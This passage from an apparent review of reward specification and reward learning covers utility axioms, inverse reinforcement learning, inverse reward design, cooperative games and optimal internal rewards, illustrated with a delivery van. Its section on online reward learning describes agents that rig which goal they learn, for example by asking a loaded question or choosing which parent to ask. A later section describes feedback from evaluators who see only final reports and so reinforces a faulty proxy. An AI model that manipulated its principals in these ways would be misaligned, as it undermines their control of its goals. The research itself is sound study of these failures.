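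Whether the reversal is a fault in the goal depends on what the margin measures. If it measures a bridge's spare capacity, a surplus on days when the van takes Y does not help hold the bridge up on days when the van takes X, so the principal should have set the condition for each trip. If it measures room under an annual emissions limit, the principal intended a surplus on some days to offset a shortfall on others, and the goal seems reasonable.

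Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study principals who put safety first and whose preferences violate only the continuity axiom. In their model, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The reward then has two components. The agent maximises the probability of staying safe and uses ordinary utility only to break ties. They show that, as with ordinary rewards, the best policy never needs to randomise and is best from every starting state. Neither property is guaranteed under constraints. The drawback is that safety takes priority however small the gain. A manager with these preferences would accept any number of lost parcels to reduce the chance of a crash by one in a billion, and would probably not send the van out at all. The researchers accept that this approach suits only objectives that must never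 be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

Variance penalties are a mixed case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. Suppose the score is the mean total minus four times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores $1.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Choosing the opposite of the first number scores 1, because the total is always 1, but the agent has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues therefore attribute the failure of a reward to capture this preference to temporal γ-indifference, and they add the missing information to the state.

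That recovers the best policy in their example, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain 0 scores 0 and an even chance of 0 or 4 scores $2 - 4 = -2$. When each is mixed equally with a certain 4, the scores become −2 and 0, so the order reverses. Here the axiom does seem to rule out a bad goal, because the principal is turning down a chance of winning 4 with no risk of loss. A principal who dislikes risk can instead use a curved utility function of the total, which requires keeping only a running total.

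### Do principals have preferences like these?

Philosophers have most reason to question the completeness axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses values that may be incomparable or incommensurable. Incomparable values, which might include happiness and justice, can't be ranked against each other. Incommensurable values, which might include a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common unit. If such values exist, a principal has to leave those features of the goal out of the reward function. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend using rewards with these limits in mind and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

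Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the manager is indifferent between two contracts, adding £1 to either one should make the manager prefer it. But if one contract is kinder to the drivers and the other fairer to the customers, the manager may still be unable to rank them after the £1 is added, and then the manager's preferences are incomplete. Incommensurability alone is less of a problem, because the axioms don't assume a common unit, only that the principal can compare lotteries and find break-even points. Once the principal has done that, however, the utilities imply an exchange rate between kindness and fairness, so a principal who rejects any such rate will have to refuse some of the comparisons.

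People also violate independence. In the economist Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer one million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so no utility function fits both answers.

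Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem states the conditions under which a reward exists and does not claim that people meet them. They also distinguish between expressing a goal and pursuing it, since someone may pursue a coherent goal irrationally. This is a good answer to experiments on human error, but it doesn't help a principal who has thought carefully and still can't rank two outcomes. Any reward function the principal gives the agent will rank them anyway, and the agent will act on that ranking.

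Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that the goals of living things fail its conditions. They argue that completeness fails because species in different niches have no common ranking, and that independence fails because an animal's needs for water, warmth and food work as limits to stay within, much like the constraint above. The argument about niches is a fair objection to treating evolution as a principal that ranks all possible species, but it has little bearing on a single forager, which never has to choose which species to be. The argument about limits depends on their defining feasibility by expected values. But an animal dies when its actual water level falls too low, and a very low utility for death can represent that without violating any axiom.

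A few goals cannot be written as a reward. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, which concerns what the agent could have done. A van that never tried to turn back has the same history whether or not the road behind it was open, so a reward computed from that history would be the same in both cases.

Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy, and whether a designer should begin with the preferences or with the reward. Markov rewards became standard partly because they are easier to compute with than some richer alternatives, such as the average reward over an endless future. A manager who begins with the reward can start training the program at once, but may learn only from the program's choices how many late parcels equal one scratched van under that reward.

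## What can the agent infer about the principal's utility function?

If a principal has clear preferences but cannot write them down as numbers, the agent can try to infer them from evidence. The depot manager might drive the van for a month while the program records the routes, say which of two past trips went better, or supply a rough reward and admit that it is rough. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function from behaviour, reversing the usual problem of finding the behaviour that earns the most reward.

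The agent can infer nothing about the principal's utility from this kind of evidence unless it assumes some link between what the principal wants and what the principal does. Researchers call this assumption a behavioural model.

### Linking preferences to behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the three standard models for demonstrations. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

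- Optimality: the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$.
- Boltzmann rationality: the demonstrator takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$. Slips happen, but expensive slips are rarer than cheap ones. The number $\beta$ measures reliability, and at $\beta = 0$ the choices are random.
- Maximum causal entropy: the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping the choices varied. Skalse and Abate justify this with two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster provided the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who sometimes slips up may do better on the direct train, and the model allows for that.

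For comparisons, the principal looks at two recorded runs and picks the better one. The usual model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the runs have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the principal picks the first with probability

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

Only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. (This sets $\beta$ to 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of utility.)

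The agent can invert the formula to infer differences in utility from the principal's choices. If the principal picks the first of two runs in a share $p$ of cases, its utility exceeds the second's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the manager prefers delivery today to delivery tomorrow in 71 answers out of 100, and delivery tomorrow to a returned parcel in 89 out of 100. The differences are about 0.9 and 2.1, so the utility of delivery tomorrow is 70% of the way from that of a returned parcel to that of delivery today. The manager's break-even lottery in the previous section gave the same figure, but these comparisons don't require the manager to think about probabilities.

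### What unlimited evidence leaves open

Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited evidence of a given kind determines the utility function behind it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure it by finding which changes to the reward would leave the evidence unchanged.

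The best-known change of this sort is potential shaping. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states where the task ends, and the new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take three states: the depot, a road junction and the customer. The van can drive straight to the customer or go through the junction. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potentials be 2 at the depot, 10 at the junction and 0 at the customer.

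| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer, direct | 6 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |
| Depot to junction | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Junction to customer | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the junction route is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the direct route 6. Under the new one, they are worth 7 and 4. Both routes have lost exactly 2, the potential of the depot, though the step-by-step rewards look quite different. The van gains $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on its way into the junction and loses 10 one step later, which discounting also reduces to 9. Such terms cancel along every path, however long, and leave only the potential of the starting state. No choice can alter that potential, so the best policy stays the same. Designers can use this deliberately when reward is sparse, since the van is rewarded as soon as it heads for the junction.

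For an agent that is trying to infer the reward, the same fact is an obstacle. A Boltzmann-rational driver makes the same choices, and even the same mistakes, under both rewards, because the gap between the routes is 3 either way. Skalse and colleagues work out what each source of evidence leaves open:

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
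| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while its expected reward stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting states, and changes to steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only changes to steps that cannot happen |
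| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments much more |

Fragments are informative because they break the cancellation. A clip of the last leg alone earns 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, so the agent can distinguish the two rewards by how a manager compares that clip with others.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of errors carries information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose delivery today is worth 1 and a return is worth 0. A manager who never made mistakes would always rank delivery today above delivery tomorrow, and delivery tomorrow above a return, whether delivery tomorrow was worth 0.7 or 0.9. The difference matters if a courier offers an 80% chance of delivery today and a return otherwise. This offer is better than certain delivery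 tomorrow if tomorrow is worth 0.7, but worse if tomorrow is worth 0.9.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result when the agent uses it. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all these sources are good enough if the agent needs only an optimal policy and will act in the environment where it learned the reward. The exception is error-free comparisons where chance affects the outcome, as with the courier.

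### The same reward on a different road

Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can cause serious errors in another. Suppose a driver's choices show that a trip on route A is worth 0.6 and a trip on route B 0.4. The natural explanation is a reward of 1 per delivery, with 60% of parcels delivered on A and 40% on B. Another reward fits equally well. It gives 1 for a delivery on B, but on A it gives nothing for a delivery and 1.5 for a returned parcel, which also averages 0.6 because 40% of A's parcels come back. If the council then resurfaces route A and 90% of its parcels get through, a trip on A is worth 0.9 under the first reward but only 0.15 under the second, so an agent that had inferred the second would choose B even if the driver wants parcels delivered.

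| | Natural reward | Odd reward |
|---|---|---|
| Route A before the repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Route B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Route A after the repair | 0.9 | 0.15 |

An agent with the odd reward drives perfectly until the road improves, then abandons the road. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any expected value in the new one. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that changing where the agent starts does no damage.

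The theorem depends on letting the reward for a delivery differ between routes. If the agent may assume that a delivery is worth the same everywhere, the odd reward is ruled out, because a gap of 0.2 in the delivery rate must then explain a gap of 0.2 in value. The manager could also expose the odd reward by comparing a delivered parcel on route A with a returned one. Demonstrations from several environments help too. None of this gives the agent any information about a kind of event that has never been possible before.

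### When the assumed link is wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent's model of the principal's behaviour is correct. Real people fit none of the standard models exactly, and the effects of this mismatch depend on which model the agent uses.

Suppose the driver takes route A on 90% of days and B on the rest. An agent that assumes optimality can explain this only by concluding that the routes are equally good, since a perfect driver would never take the worse one. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that no departure from the optimality model is safe in general. By contrast, an agent that uses the Boltzmann model can identify the best policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of the mistakes. To rank all the policies correctly, however, the agent can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$, an error that scales all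 the rewards by the same factor.

If $\beta$ changes partway through the questions, the agent can make the wrong choice. Suppose the manager compares delivery tomorrow with a return late in the day, when fatigue has halved the reliability of the answers. The observed difference of 2.1 then corresponds to a true difference of 4.2, so delivery tomorrow is worth about 0.82 instead of 0.70. The agent doesn't know about the fatigue, so it still uses 0.70 and accepts the courier's 80% offer, which the manager would have turned down.

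Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an error in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In the depot and junction example, suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.89, so the junction route is worth $0.89 \times 10 = 8.9$ and the direct route 6. The agent assumes 0.90. One reward function that then fits the driver's behaviour assigns $-891.1$ to going to the junction and 1,000 to the last leg, because $-891.1 + 0.90 \times 1000 = 8.9$. At the driver's actual discount factor, this reward function values the junction route at $-1.1$, which makes the direct route better.

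The example also shows how much the theorem relies on the worst case. That case arises only if the agent explains a few ordinary trips with rewards a hundred times larger than necessary, and a learning algorithm biased toward small rewards would not choose them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful result. They too can construct a person whose behaviour differs very slightly from the model and ruins the inference, but the construction changes that person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a smoothness condition they prove that

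$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; D$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters of the reward, $D$ measures how far the person's action probabilities differ from the model's in the situations the person visits, and a larger $c$ means that the evidence distinguishes rewards more sharply. Better models of people therefore give a tighter guarantee. The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less appealing as a parameter rises, it does not become more appealing as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, but small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward in their simulated tasks or with human players.

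Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to behaviour. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for route A are close together but lead to opposite choices. They are right about the choice, but a principal who truly cares so little loses little from the wrong route. However, the agent may not be able to identify such a principal from behaviour, because a careful person who is almost indifferent can behave in the same way as a careless person with strong preferences.

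### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

If no fixed model of people is right, the agent might try to learn the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to identify them. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The agent observes only the resulting policy, $p(R)$, and for any reward there is some planner that produces that policy.

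A driver who uses route A every day may want to make deliveries and choose well, may want parcels to come back undelivered and choose as badly as possible, or may want nothing and follow a habit. All three accounts predict the same trips, including in every new town where the agent might watch the driver, because the planner in each account can adapt.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, makes this problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The pure-habit account needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is about as short as any account can be, whereas a realistic list of human biases is long. Reversing both the planner and the reward, from a competent person who wants deliveries to a perverse one who wants returns,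 adds almost nothing to the length. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that the agent needs what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot learn from any amount of observation.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the proof and ask how little an agent must assume to infer what a person wants. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An agent with the wrong model of the student's bias might infer that the student loves writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same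 way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Either of these further assumptions rules out the perverse driver. If the depot pays a bonus per delivery one week and the driver earns plenty of it, the driver can evidently pursue a goal competently, and the agent can apply that knowledge to the other weeks.

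Their experiments, on small navigation tasks with simulated people, gave mixed results. Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from imitating the planner with a neural network outweighed the gains from learning it. This was a limitation of 2019 methods and doesn't affect the logical point. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, so people must already share the kind of assumptions required. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. An agent can learn a good deal about a principal's biases once someone tells it that the principal is broadly competent.

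### Treating a written reward as evidence

The agent can also treat a rough reward as evidence of what the principal wants, like the principal's other actions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The written reward therefore doesn't assign lava a sensible value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

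Their link between preference and behaviour is that designers tend to write rewards which work well in the environment they had in mind. Let $w^*$ be the true reward, $\tilde w$ the written one and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true return of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M]\big)$$

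The agent applies this in four steps.

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward.
2. For each candidate true reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would be, compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.
3. It combines the results with its prior beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability to each candidate.
4. In the new environment, it chooses a plan that does well even under the worst of the plausible candidates.

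Since the training maps had no lava, the third step does not change the probabilities of candidates that differ only about lava. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and the robot loses 1 point per step. A direct path takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 8. The direct path scores −14, −4 or +6, and the detour always scores −8. The direct path averages −4, so a robot that averaged over its uncertainty would still drive into the lava. In the fourth step, the robot compares the worst cases, −14 and −8, and selects the detour.

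In small simulated maps, this method kept the robot off the lava much more reliably than taking the reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, because the robot went to a target that both sensors detected. It did less well when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold.

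The method protects much less against the designer's initial mistakes than against omissions. The depot's scan log rewards route B even in the situation the manager wrote it for. An agent that assumed the manager had chosen a reward suited to that situation would therefore take the log as evidence that the manager likes route B.

### Learning from a principal who is teaching

A demonstrator who knows that the agent is watching can do better than act normally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the principal and the agent as two players in a game with identical payoffs. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the principal observes. The game runs as follows:

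1. The principal knows $\theta$, and the agent begins with a probability for each possible value.
2. Both act, and the agent revises its probabilities according to how a principal with each value of $\theta$ would have acted.
3. Their actions change the state of the world and earn a reward, which counts equally for both, and the next round begins.

Suppose the manager drives on the first day and the program drives on the next ten, when route A will be closed. Every manager values route A at 1. One type of manager values route B at 0.9 and route C at 0, and the other type values B at 0 and C at 0.9. If the manager takes A, the best route, on the first day, the program learns nothing about the manager's type. It then has to guess between B and C, and the expected total is $1 + 10 \times 0.45 = 5.5$. If the manager instead takes the better of B and C, the first day is worth 0.9 rather than 1,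 but the program learns the type, and the total is $0.9 + 10 \times 0.9 = 9.9$.

Teaching works only if the manager chooses the trip in order to teach and the program interprets it that way. If the program treated the choice of B as an ordinary demonstration, it would infer that the manager prefers B to A and would keep choosing B after route A reopened.

The game can be reduced to a decision problem for a single planner who does not see the whole state. The planner has to prescribe an action for every possible value of $\theta$ at once, so the number of possible prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of values. With three routes and ten types of manager, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ prescriptions for each day. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using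 the fact that the human has full information. It also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the simulated human taught through its actions and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent that earns reward while still learning its reward function has a reason to interfere with the learning. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines its goal, so it has a reason to ask the mother.

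A learning process is called riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward it expects to learn. With a riggable process, an agent may accept a sure loss. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 available after asking the father, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under both goals.

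*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* tests this agent on a small grid, with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, it gives each goal half the weight in its score, so it maximizes that score by never asking and going straight for the money, which gives it $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the correct goal, this earns only −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

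An agent can still exploit a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is still one half, so what the agent learns on average is the same. But it can now earn the reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

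Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts the agent's actions cannot alter. An instruction to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now doesn't meet this requirement, since the agent can write the reward itself. The requirement is met if the agent must instead maximise the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so would give it no information about what would have been written. Any learning process has a counterfactual version of this kind. The drawback is that the principal must define in advance what counts as asking and answering, and a process that people can modify as they go along will almost certainly be riggable.

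The cooperative game meets the stronger requirement because $\theta$ is a fixed fact about the principal. An agent that gets a flattering answer by asking a loaded question has learned little about $\theta$, and if its model of the principal is good, it will give that answer little weight. If a poor model leads it to take every answer at face value, the agent again has an incentive to ask loaded questions.

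### Feedback in 2026

Most of these results come from small simulated worlds, and the AI systems that developers train on feedback have changed a great deal since. In 2026, developers still use comparisons in training large language models, often by fitting a separate reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Other models now do much of the judging that people once did, and automatic checks score many answers in mathematics and programming, so the behavioural model is now an assumption about how all these judges behave.

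The formula assumes, in part, that the judge compares what happened in the two runs, which is increasingly doubtful. AI agents now work for hours at a time, and a judge who reads the final report sees only a small part of what the agents did. The judge's choice then depends on what the judge believes happened.

Suppose an evaluator sees the depot's scans but not the customers' confirmations, and takes each scan for a delivery. The reward model learns that scans are good, and the program settles on route B, just as it did with the scan log. Human feedback then reproduces the faulty proxy it was meant to replace. Knowing that scans are unreliable in general doesn't help the evaluator much. Only 10 of the 16 scans were deliveries, so a cautious evaluator might count each scan as 0.625 of a parcel. Route B had 9 scans in ten trips and route A had 7, so route B still scores higher, at 0.56 parcels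 per trip against 0.44.

To get the order right, the evaluator must know that six in seven scans on route A correspond to a delivery, and four in nine on route B. The evaluator can't learn those figures from more comparisons on the same screen, but could learn them from the customers' confirmations.

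## Should a limited learner be given the principal's own objective?

Suppose the depot stops relying on scans and instead rewards the program with one unit for each delivered parcel, which is exactly what the manager wants. If the program has limited foresight, this may still be the wrong reward.

Suppose a manager wants a van to deliver as many parcels as possible, but the program that schedules it looks only one day ahead. The van currently delivers 0.6 parcels a day on route A. A day in the workshop delivers none but raises the rate to 0.8 for the next ten days, so over 11 days the workshop plan delivers 8 parcels, compared with 6.6 for driving every day. The program never books the workshop, because driving delivers more that day. If the manager adds a reward of 1 for any service that is due, the program books the service and customers get more parcels, even though the manager places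 no value on the service itself.

A program that planned 11 days ahead would not need the bonus, which could lead it to choose a worse plan. If a service raised the rate only to 0.62, the workshop plan would deliver 6.2 parcels, fewer than driving every day would, but the bonus would bring its score to 7.2. So the best reward to send depends on the learner as well as on the principal's preferences.

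Economists reached this result by asking why people care about food when natural selection favours only offspring. Computer scientists reached it by comparing rewards for agents with poor memory, short foresight or faulty models of the world. In both cases the goal is changed because the agent is limited, not because a principal may gain a strategic advantage by misreporting its goal to others.

### The optimal reward problem

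The reward that a principal uses to judge an agent need not be the reward that the agent learns from. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the problem as choosing the second so that the agent does as well as possible by the first:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h)\,\big], \qquad h \sim \langle A(R), M \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $h$ is the history that agent $A$ produces in environment $M$ when it learns from $R$, and $U(h)$ is the value of that history to the principal. The agent's learning rule, memory and foresight all affect $h$, so changing any of them can change which reward is best. If the candidates include the principal's own reward, $R^*$ can't do worse than that reward. Potential shaping is too narrow for this problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and a limited agent may be unable to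 follow that policy.

The founding experiments are those of Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They conjecture, without proving it, that an agent with no limits gains nothing from a different reward, since it would already earn the highest possible return from the principal's own. For limited agents they used the same method each time:

1. Choose an environment in which a particular limit hurts the agent.
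2. Write a reward with adjustable weights on features that might offset the limit.
3. Simulate the agent with many different weights, and keep the ones that give the principal the highest score.

### A forager that cannot see its food

Most of their tests use a simulated bird that hunts worms. In the first two, the bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one of the three dead ends has a worm. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The principal's score is the number of worms eaten.

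In one version the bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it, and does not remember where it has just looked. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world treats the present view as all the information there is. The model goes on predicting food where the bird has eaten before, so the bird gets stuck. (Waiting where it last ate is hopeless, because the next worm is always somewhere else.)

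Sorg and colleagues gave the reward two parts:

$$R = \beta_1 \times [\text{has just eaten}] \;+\; \beta_2 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The bonus is 0 for repeating an action at once and 0.9 for an action last taken ten steps ago. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus, so an action that the bird had neglected for a long time was worth almost seven times as much as a worm.

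| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating alone | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Reward for eating plus the bonus | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent, which keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The bird that received the principal's own objective ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than a bird moving at random. With the bonus, it ate about one every 13 steps, compared with one every 9 steps for the unbounded agent. The bonus sends the bird round the corridors in turn, which makes up for much of the missing memory, even though it contains no information about where the food is.

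In the other version, the bird can see the worm but considers only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no foresight, it acts at random whatever the reward. With eight steps, it can always plan its way to the worm, and rewarding only eating is already optimal. The bonus helped only between these extremes, where it sometimes helped as much as two more steps of planning.

A different limit called for nearly the opposite reward. In a third environment, the middle of the grid is a dark room where the bird's sensor can't tell two squares apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the model's predictions kept failing, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the bird rewarded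 only for eating and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room.

With rounded weights, this reward also worked in a fourth environment, where a fan blew the bird back. That is encouraging, but the environments are tiny and the researchers chose the features with the limits in mind. A designer who didn't know which limit was hurting an agent's performance could not tell whether to send the agent into places it models badly or keep it out of them.

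A short life also limits a learner. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested an agent that finds food in two boxes. It has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one condition the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried rewarded eating, but also gave the hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half-open than in other states. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and was ready when the food arrived.

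Singh and colleagues note that, in an unchanging world, an agent rewarded only for eating could have learned the best policy, given enough time and a suitable learning method.

### Why people value food for its own sake

These experiments are relevant to the economists' puzzle because selection could in principle have produced people who cared only about offspring and valued food only as a means to having them. Robson and Robalino use a small example to explain why learning from offspring would work badly. Option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1. Option B gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. An individual tries each option once, then commits to the one that gave more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tied.

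A does better in the trial with probability 4/9, the two tie with probability 4/9, and B does better with probability 1/9. Since half of the ties lead to B, the individual commits to the worse option a third of the time. Three trials of each option would still leave a 21% chance of error, and few individuals could fit six trials into a lifetime. An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake and averages 5/3 offspring, compared with 4/3 for one who commits to B.

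Samuelson and Swinkels give a different reason, which applies even when the agent has evidence but misreads it. In their model, the agent estimates how much an act such as eating would change its chance of success, meaning survival and reproduction. When the estimate is $\delta$, the true change is on average $a + b\delta$. Success has a utility of 1, and selection can attach a further utility $y$ to the act itself, so the agent eats if $y + \delta > 0$. The best value is $y = a/b$.

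Let $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$. An agent whose estimate is −0.1 would skip the meal, though eating would raise its chances by 0.05. The true break-even point is an estimate of −0.2, so a taste for eating worth 0.2 makes every decision correct on average. This holds even if the agent usually overrates food, because errors matter only in close decisions. An estimate of 0.6 when the truth is 0.4 does no harm, since the agent should eat either way.

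The taste should also be stronger when the agent's judgement is poorer. If $b$ is only 0.1, the best $y$ is 1, equal to the difference between certain success and certain failure, and the agent will eat regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds. They also prove that an agent who interprets its evidence correctly needs no such taste.

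A single taste for food can't suit every situation, because hunters can judge the dangers of a hunt better than the risk of famine. A taste strong enough to make them eat the meat in front of them would also make them hunt on days when they should stay home. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can do better by adding discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten. If eating is worth 0.2 and leaving visible food uneaten subtracts 0.3, the incentive to eat visible food is 0.5, while the incentive to hunt is still 0.2. This would explain why people put the cashews away when they want to save their appetite for dinner.

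### Combining a taste with local knowledge

Rayo and Robson work out how strong a taste should be when the individual also has useful information. In their simplest case, offspring fall with the square of the distance between the action $x$ and the best action, which nobody knows exactly. The experience of past generations points to $s$, and the individual's own evidence points to $t$. If $\lambda$ is the share of the total precision that belongs to the ancestral experience, the best choice is the weighted average $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$. The individual makes exactly this choice if its utility is

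$$U = y - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x-s)^2$$

where $y$ is its number of offspring.

Suppose $x$ is the size of a meal, and ancestral experience points to 10 units while the individual's own evidence points to 6. If the ancestral experience is three times as precise, $\lambda$ is 3/4 and the individual eats 9 units, which is too much judging by its own evidence alone. Someone who had both the ancestors' experience and the individual's evidence would also choose 9.

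Rayo and Robson illustrate the formula with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings together are more dangerous. There are few good reasons to approach a bear, so an inborn fear can safely dominate. Whether to cross a river depends on local facts, which the hiker is better placed to judge.

The same arrangement causes errors when conditions change. If food becomes so plentiful that 6 units is the right amount, the individual still eats 9 even though its own evidence is correct. The more reliable ancestral experience used to be, the larger the error now. Rayo and Robson mention contraception, which lets people have sex without producing the offspring that made a taste for sex useful. They also cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and families became smaller, as evidence that people readily give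 up offspring for other things.

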